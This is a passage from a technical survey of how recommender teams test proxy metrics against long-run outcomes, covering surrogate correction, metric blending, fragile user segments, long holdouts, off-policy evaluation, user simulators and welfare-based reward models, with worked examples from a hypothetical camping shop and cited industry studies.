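Here $\hat\tau^x$ and $\hat\tau^y$ are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star, $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the true effects, and $\Omega_{12}$ is the covariance of the sampling noise. If the shop has mostly tested clickbait, $\Sigma_{12}$ might be −0.2, because changes that raised clicks lowered spending. With $\Omega_{12}$ at 0.5, the observed covariance would be 0.3, and clicks would look like a good proxy. Tests four times as large would cut $\Omega_{12}$ to 0.125, making the observed covariance negative.

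Teams that cannot run larger tests can estimate $\Omega_{12}$ from individual users' data and subtract it. Alternatively, they can randomly split the users in each past test into two halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and on spending in the other. Splitting removes the shared noise because chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, but it also makes each estimate less precise.

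Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing the noise can be a mistake when a team only wants to rank candidate proxies. Provenzano, who works at the fashion retailer Zalando, gives an example with two candidates:

| | True covariance | Noise covariance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and it ranks first on both the observed and the corrected figures. But the team has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments, and subtracting the noise covariance doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the gap has a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98% of the time and the corrected one only about 69%. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be equally reliable.

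The argument depends on whether good proxies also share more noise with the north star. They did in an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Provenzano used split halves to measure how well each candidate actually tracked the north star, then compared the ranking on this measure with the ranking by noise correlation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65. Metrics that were associated with high long-run value across customers also tended to respond to the same changes as long-run value did.

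In simulations based on this archive, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of candidate pairs correctly, and the most aggressive correction ordered 64% correctly. A mild correction, which adjusted for noise in the proxy but not for the shared noise, did best at 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and nearly all the corrections beat it, so the uncorrected method's advantage came from that noise. On held-out real experiments, the other methods did better or worse than the uncorrected one much as the simulation had predicted, but no single difference was statistically significant.

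The archive was unusually hard to learn from. Only about 10% of the variation in measured north star effects reflected true effects, and a few experiments had so much influence that, for the typical candidate, the archive held only as much information as about ten experiments. Correction can help when the north star is more reliable or there are many more experiments. It is also the right choice when clickbait is common, because customers who click more then tend to spend more, but changes that raise clicks don't tend to raise spending. A team that wants to forecast the size of a long-run effect still needs the corrected relation, because a correct ranking doesn't show how large the effects are.

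### Blending a proxy with the north star

Sometimes a test does measure the north star, but too imprecisely to decide on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects:

$$\hat Z = a\,\hat P + (1-a)\,\hat Y$$

$\hat P$ is the effect on the proxy and $\hat Y$ the effect on the north star. The team launches a change if $\hat Z$ is significantly positive, and chooses $a$ to maximise the expected gain in the north star from such launches. For large enough tests, the best weights are nearly proportional to

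$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how true effects on the two metrics vary together across past experiments, and $\Omega$ describes how the two metrics vary together across individual users. $\Gamma$ is the covariance of each metric's true effect with the north star's, $z$ is the threshold for significance, and $n$ is the number of users per group. As $n$ grows, the noise term approaches zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

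Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. At the median size of about five million members per group, the best blend had 52% of its weight on clicks. Below about two million, all the weight was on clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% was on plays. Chou estimated that the blend would have produced more plays per test than either metric alone wherever it used both. Clicks alone would have done better than plays alone even in the largest tests.

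Larger tests make a proxy-only rule more likely to launch changes that do nothing for the north star, because they detect those changes' real effects on the proxy more reliably. Chou's simulation settings imply that, when true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, such a rule would launch 28% of these changes with 1,000 users in each group and 45% with 20,000.

Blending clicks and plays into one metric does not solve the problem of delayed effects. Netflix measured both over the same period, and Chou notes that clicks are less closely tied to long-term engagement than plays are. If a change slowly erodes trust, clicks and plays may both rise during the test, in which case any weighted average of them will too.

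### Users for whom the proxy is wrong

A proxy that is right on average can still be wrong for some users. Suppose 80% of the camping shop's customers are new and 20% are regulars. A new feed adds half a session a week for both groups, but it bores the regulars after a month.

| | Share of customers | Weekly sessions | Active days in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | 80% | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Regulars | 20% | +0.5 | −2.0 |
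| Everyone | 100% | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Sessions correctly predict the overall gain and conceal the harm to regulars, who may be the shop's most valuable customers.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) offers a way to search for such groups. It calls a segment "fragile" in a given test if the proxy's effect within the segment has the opposite sign to the long-run effect on all users. In simulated tests on advertising data from Criteo, 13% of segment results were fragile. On data from a short-video service, 68% were, although the proxy's overall effect had the same sign as the long-run effect in 97% of tests.

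These figures are weak evidence that proxies fail for particular users. Amudala did not correct for the number of segments, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance. The definition also compares a segment's proxy with everyone's long-run outcome. It would miss the regulars in the example, whose active days fall while their sessions and the overall outcome rise. If their sessions had fallen too, it would have flagged them, even though the proxy would have correctly indicated the fall in their active days.

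Amudala also reports that decisions based on the best proxy agreed with the long-run outcome in about 98% of tests. But those decisions were to launch all 80 simulated changes, and launching was right for 79 of them, so always launching would have matched the outcome just as often. The camping shop could run a more useful check by comparing each segment's short-run and long-run effects in tests large and long enough to measure both.

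### Long-run holdouts

These checks require some long experiments. At least seven platforms run tests of a single feature for three months or more. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months, and Facebook's notification test lasted over a year. A company can also keep a holdout group long after a launch. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", whether to build a surrogate or to check one.

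Showing that an index is safe takes many long tests, although a single one can reveal a bad index. If an index gets the sign right in ten out of ten long tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row, assuming the long tests measure the sign without error.

Companies stop obviously harmful changes early and reserve long holdouts for their most important launches. An archive of long tests is thus a biased sample, with few of the harmful changes that an index most needs to detect.

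The product being tested can also change during a long test. A company may keep improving a redesigned home page throughout a year-long experiment, and recommenders retrain on new data even if nobody changes the code. The result then reflects a series of versions, but the company will keep only the last one. Training data shared between the test groups can also make the comparison less clear, as it can in shorter tests.

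A short test and a long one may cover different people. A customer who opens the camping app every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, while one who opens it once a month has roughly a one-in-four chance. If the new recommender suits frequent visitors and puts off occasional ones, the short test will give too much weight to the frequent visitors. An index built from that week's data cannot correct for this, because the data include no behaviour from customers who didn't open the app that week.

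## Tying proxies to outcomes before a live test

A surrogate index can shorten a live test, but the team still has to run one. Teams have more ideas than they can test live, so before a live test they also use past experiments, logs or models of their users to check whether a proxy tracks the outcome.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Offline scores and live results for several versions | A fitted relation between score and outcome | Versions unlike those tested |
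| Off-policy evaluation | Logged choices, their probabilities and their outcomes | An estimate of a new policy's outcome | Choices the old policy rarely made |
| Simulation | A model of how users behave | The outcome among simulated users | Changes that real users react to differently |
| Reward modelling | Logged slates and responses, plus starting assumptions | A predicted outcome for any slate | Slates with few relevant responses |

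### Calibrating offline metrics at OTTO

To learn whether an offline metric predicts live results, a team has to run several versions of its recommender that score differently on that metric. Maintaining a separate model for each version is expensive. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, avoided this at the German online shop OTTO by training a single model that could behave in many ways.

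The model learned to predict which product a shopper would click next and whether she would order it. During training, it received a random pair of weights for these two goals as an extra input, and the training algorithm combined the two losses with the same weights. Afterwards, the engineers could shift the model towards clicks or orders by changing that input. For two weeks in 2024, they gave each of five random groups of users a different setting. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions.

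The researchers scored each setting on stored data. Recall was the share of clicks for which the model had ranked the clicked product in its top 20. *Order density* was the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order in the same session. They then fitted a regression for each pairing of an offline metric with a live result:

| Offline metric | Live result | Change in result for a 1% rise in the metric | 95% interval |
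|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Shifting the model towards clicks lowered OTTO's conversion rate but increased its total orders. A 1% rise in recall brought 0.9% more clicks and 0.2% fewer orders per click, or about 0.7% more orders.

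The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats every impression as a separate observation though many came from the same users. A bigger limitation is that the experiment varied only one setting, so any offline metric that rose steadily as the model shifted towards clicks would have appeared to predict the click rate. The camping shop might instead raise recall with a larger model that is better at predicting what customers would have bought anyway, and its sales might not rise. OTTO's figures apply to variants of one model on one site over two weeks.

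Wilm and Normann also suggest a version for models with only one goal. They add a second loss that pushes the model towards scoring all products equally, which makes its recommendations worse by a controlled amount. This would show the camping shop what it loses when recall falls, but a better model might not bring a matching gain.

### Estimating a new policy's outcome from logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. The standard method, *inverse propensity scoring*, reweights the logged outcomes:

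$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

In record $i$, the system had information $x_i$ about the user, showed item $a_i$ and observed outcome $r_i$. The logging policy showed that item with probability $\pi_0$, and the new policy would show it with probability $\pi$. The estimate is right on average if the logged probabilities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of making every choice the new policy makes.

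An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any single sample. Suppose the camping shop wants to evaluate a policy that always shows the dry bag, which the old policy showed with probability 0.00001. Each click on the dry bag then gets a weight of 100,000. In a million records, the dry bag appears about ten times. If its true click rate is 2%, there is an 82% chance that nobody clicked on it and the estimate is zero. One click gives an estimate of 10%, and two clicks give 20%.

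The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 1,000, one click adds only 0.1% to the estimate, which now averages 0.02%, a hundredth of the true rate. An existing policy with a 1% click rate would look much better than the dry bag policy, whose true rate is 2%. Rohde points out that such fixes favour new policies that resemble the old one. This is reasonable if the old policy was already good, but reweighting the data does not test that assumption.

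Off-policy estimates work better for comparing similar policies. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated A/B tests using Kuaishou data that record how 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 videos. For one pair of similar policies, comparing the two groups' averages picked the worse policy in 27.49% of trials, while reweighting only one policy's logs picked it in 9.05%.

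Both reweighted estimates come from the same records, which cancels much of the random error when they are compared. Suppose the old policy shows a tent 20% of the time and the new one 22%. A purchase of that tent has full weight in an A/B test, but a weight of only 0.1 in the reweighted difference between the policies. The advantage disappears when the policies differ a lot, because some weights become very large. The method also requires policies that choose at random with known probabilities.

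### Offline and live results at Netflix

Netflix obtains those probabilities by serving a small share of its traffic at random and recording the exact probability of each choice. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) used these records to evaluate models that choose which image or preview clip to show for a title. In their experience, knowing the exact probabilities matters most for getting offline estimates to track live results. Choosing among one title's images is a much smaller problem than choosing among all titles.

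Netflix had a separate model for each of five image formats. The team tried giving the models information about what each image shows, merging the five models into one, and doing both:

| Change | Offline estimate for the "short panel" format | Live change in Netflix's discovery metric |
|---|---|---|
| Information about image content | +1.1% | −0.03%, not significant |
| One model for all formats | +2.2% | +0.02%, not significant |
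| Both | +5.7% | +0.13%, significant |

The offline estimates correctly identified the winner. Gains were largest in the short panel, but a 2.2% gain there did not lead to a detectable gain overall. In this case, the estimates were more useful for ranking the candidates than for predicting how much users would benefit.

The team also tested two models for choosing preview clips and reports that they ranked in the same order offline and live. But the live gains were 0.187% and 0.193%. If their *p*-values were just under 0.02, each gain had a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, much larger than the 0.006-point difference between them, so the live test could not establish which model was better.

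Netflix uses a proxy that takes even less effort to compute to eliminate weak candidates, but not to pick the winner. A simple model predicts each title's most popular clip from numerical descriptions of the clips, and engineers drop the types of description that produce poor predictions. Kong and colleagues write that this check has never discarded a candidate that would have won, but they report live tests of only the top two candidates, which cannot confirm the claim.

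### Learning ranking weights at ShareChat

Off-policy learning is well suited to setting the weights in a feed's ranking score, because there are only a few of them. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues used it at the social-media company ShareChat to weight predictions of nine actions, such as likes and shares (*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, 2024).

ShareChat gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks and recorded what they did. Almost no one received the exact weights the team wanted to evaluate, so the team averaged the behavior of users with similar weights. Defining "similar" narrowly leaves few users and a noisy estimate, while defining it broadly includes users with quite different weights and pulls the estimate towards the average for everyone.

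Jeunen and colleagues advise against drawing the weights uniformly from a range. If eight weights are drawn uniformly and independently, all eight fall in the middle 80% of their ranges only 17% of the time, so few users get weights near the current settings. A normal distribution puts more users there.

To limit the winner's curse, ShareChat's algorithm maximised the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. The usual interval is too narrow when a few records carry most of the weight. If one of 1,000 records has a weight of 100,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the data are about as informative as a single record. In simulations, the team's correction for this *effective sample size* produced reliable intervals with as little as a sixtieth of the data.

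ShareChat wanted to maximise retention, but the retention estimate was so noisy that its interval allowed for a 300% increase. The team therefore used another proxy, a combination of metrics fitted to past A/B tests to detect changes in the north star more reliably. It tested the resulting weights on two video platforms for two weeks each:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 6.4 million | 10 million |
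| Combined metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The new weights beat settings that engineers had hand-tuned over several rounds of live tests, which is good evidence that logs can be used to improve a proxy before launch. But on platform A, the combined metric rose with no detectable change in retention, and any increase in retention was probably below 0.07%.

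### Is the simulator good enough?

Aouali and colleagues consider inverse propensity scoring impractical for production recommenders and argue for simulation instead. A team can simulate users whose responses to any recommendation it knows, then check whether its training method finds good recommendations for them. These users need not closely resemble real ones, because the aim is to find faults in the method before training on real logs. More ambitiously, the team can fit a simulator to real responses, use it to predict how new recommenders would perform, and deploy the best one directly. It then has to show that the simulator is good enough for that decision.

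The Criteo team suggests checking whether simulated data resemble real data, but a simulator that reproduces past behaviour may still mispredict the effect of a change. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with an A/B test of two ranking policies on a large Asian shopping platform. They ran both policies on 10,000 simulated users and divided the simulated effect on the click rate by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

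| Simulator | Next actions predicted exactly | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|
| AlignUSER | 25% | 0.02 |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 0.16 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 0.19 |
| STA | 29% | 0.30 |
| OPTD, the team's own | 32% | 0.71 |

Customer-R1 and OPTD were almost equally good at predicting the next action, but one reproduced 19% of the real effect and the other 71%. Predicting individual actions is therefore a poor test of whether a simulator can replace an experiment. AlignUSER's simulated page visits had correlated with real ones across 55 past tests on a food platform, but here it reproduced almost none of the effect. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overstated the effect by factors of 1.6 and 2.2, while a small untrained model reproduced almost none of it.

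All eight simulators predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but they were all compared against the same A/B test, so this is limited evidence that they are reliable. If OPTD's estimate were always 71% of the real effect, the platform could scale it up. Checking whether that ratio holds would take many more A/B tests, including some in which the new policy lost.

A team also needs to know how a simulator responds to a recommender unlike those in its training data. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,146 conversations between paid participants and shopping assistants at Google. About a fifth of the tasks went to an assistant designed to be unhelpful. The researchers built simulators from conversations with the helpful assistant, then tested them on the unhelpful one. The simulators produced more frustrated replies and accepted fewer recommendations, much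 as real people did. A simulator that relied only on a written prompt adapted less realistically.

However, a trained classifier could tell simulated conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy. Even a simple method based on words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Unnatural wording might not matter if the simulated customer still chose the right product. Meshi and colleagues leave open how realistic a simulator needs to be.

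A simulator used to train a recommender is also a proxy, so it carries the risk of reward hacking. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that policies may exploit a simulator's quirks and that a simulator with access to users' future behaviour will give overly optimistic results. The simulator in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) avoids the second problem by using only information from before the test it predicts.

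### Using similarity as a starting assumption

Rohde proposes modelling the outcome directly. His model would use the whole slate of products and what the shop knows about a customer to predict whether she will click and on which product. The second prediction uses information that a simple reward model discards, which is that she preferred the product she clicked to the others on display.

Co-occurrence and similarity would enter only through a *prior*, the estimate the model starts with before it has any responses. For a single type of customer and product, the calculation could be as simple as

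$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m\,p_0 + c}{m + n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the purchase rate estimated from co-occurrence, $m$ is the number of showings that estimate counts as, $n$ is the number of times the shop has shown the product, and $c$ is the number of times it has sold it. Suppose the co-occurrence estimate is that 0.1% of tent buyers would buy a dry bag, and the shop counts this as 1,000 showings. The true purchase rate when the shop shows them the bag is 4%.

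| Times shown | Purchases | Estimated purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2.05% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 3.65% |

A pure co-occurrence score would keep the dry bag near the bottom no matter how well it sold when shown. With the prior, the ranking gradually depends more on how customers actually respond.

The full version also shares evidence between similar customers and products through a *matrix normal* prior. Suppose tent buyers and tarpaulin buyers have a similarity of 0.8, and dry bags and rucksack covers have a similarity of 0.5. The prior multiplies these to give a correlation of 0.4 between the effects of showing dry bags to tent buyers and showing rucksack covers to tarpaulin buyers. If the covers did better than expected with tarpaulin buyers, the estimate for dry bags with tent buyers would rise too.

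The model would keep a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single best estimate. Computing these ranges exactly is impractical for a large shop, so Rohde would use variational inference, which approximates them with simpler distributions. He argues that deep-learning software has made variational inference much easier.

A model can still attribute to the product an effect that came from the customer. Suppose the old recommender showed expensive tents only to big spenders, and the new model has no data on past spending. It will credit the expensive tents with sales that depended on who saw them. Rohde notes that this often happens when separate teams build the click and purchase models using different information about customers. He recommends giving every model the same information or replacing them with a single model.

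Rohde's paper makes a theoretical case and reports no experiments of its own. He cites a 2020 study by Sakhi and colleagues for the prior, and a model that he and others developed at Criteo for whole slates. Aouali's thesis also gives theoretical support for sharing information between items. But Rohde gives no live result in which the combined approach beats a well-tuned proxy.

Critics would probably reply that in a catalogue of millions, most customer-product pairs would have no responses, so the estimates for those pairs would still come almost entirely from co-occurrence or similarity. A low starting estimate could also keep the shop from showing dry bags often enough to correct it. The model's ranges would help identify products worth trying, but the shop would have to give up some sales to try them.

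Storage is less of an obstacle. If the model describes each of a million products with 100 numbers, a simple approximation stores one extra number for the uncertainty in each of those numbers, making 200 million in all. Choosing a whole slate is harder. The Criteo model assumes that products in a slate do not affect each other in complicated ways, and Rohde concedes that finding the best slate would be infeasible without this assumption. His approach would help most with popular products and common interests, where the shop has enough responses to override a bad prior.

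### Counting price and willingness to pay

A reward model can also aim for something other than clicks. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2024), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, point out that a click costs the user nothing, while a purchase costs her the price. In their model, customer $i$ would pay up to $w_{ij}$ for product $j$, which has price $p_j$. She chooses among the products $D$ that she knows about, or buys nothing:

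$$P(i \text{ buys } j) = \frac{e^{(w_{ij}-p_j)/\kappa_i}}{1+\sum_{k \in D} e^{(w_{ik}-p_k)/\kappa_i}}$$

The constant $\kappa_i$ is larger for customers whose choices are less predictable. A recommendation adds a product to $D$. The system estimates willingness to pay from past purchases, using vectors for customers and products as in matrix factorisation.

The objective is *welfare*, the buyer's gain plus the seller's revenue. If buyer $i$ is willing to pay $w_{ij}$ for item $j$ and buys it at price $p_j$, welfare is $(w_{ij} - p_j) + p_j = w_{ij}$, so the recommender favors sales to people with a high willingness to pay.

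Because the price cancels out, welfare does not depend on how the benefit is split between the customer and the shop. Suppose a customer would pay up to €250 for a tent priced at €200, or up to €230 for one priced at €120, and would buy whichever the shop recommended. The first tent scores higher on welfare, at €250 against €230, although she would gain €50 from it and €110 from the second. Counting the shop's profit instead of its revenue can reverse the ranking. If the tents cost the shop €150 and €70, the combined gains are €100 and €160, so the second scores higher.

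Heymann and colleagues tested the idea on simulated customers, because real sales data do not reveal the most that each buyer would have paid. These are the average results per customer in one simulation:

| What the recommender maximised | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 6.8 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Buyer's gain | 6.6 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Seller's revenue | 4.4 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
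| Sales, with each sale treated like a click | 4.9 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

Maximising revenue produced almost as much total welfare as maximising welfare directly, but buyers lost about a third of their gain. A team that reported only total welfare would hardly notice that loss. Across six simulations, taking price into account raised welfare by 8% to 68% compared with the same model without price. But the simulated customers followed the model's own decision rule, so real gains could be much smaller.

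### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Willingness to pay is closer to user value than a click is, but the shop still infers it from purchases. The customer who spent a cold night in a summer sleeping bag may have been willing to pay €60 for it before the trip. If the bag cost €40, her purchase adds €60 to measured welfare. It would also count as a unit sold in a calibration like OTTO's and as a success in reweighted logs. A simulator fitted to the shop's data would reproduce the purchase, and a reward model trained on sales would recommend the bag to similar customers. All of these methods can use a different outcome, such as a survey answer after the trip, but only if the shop collects it.
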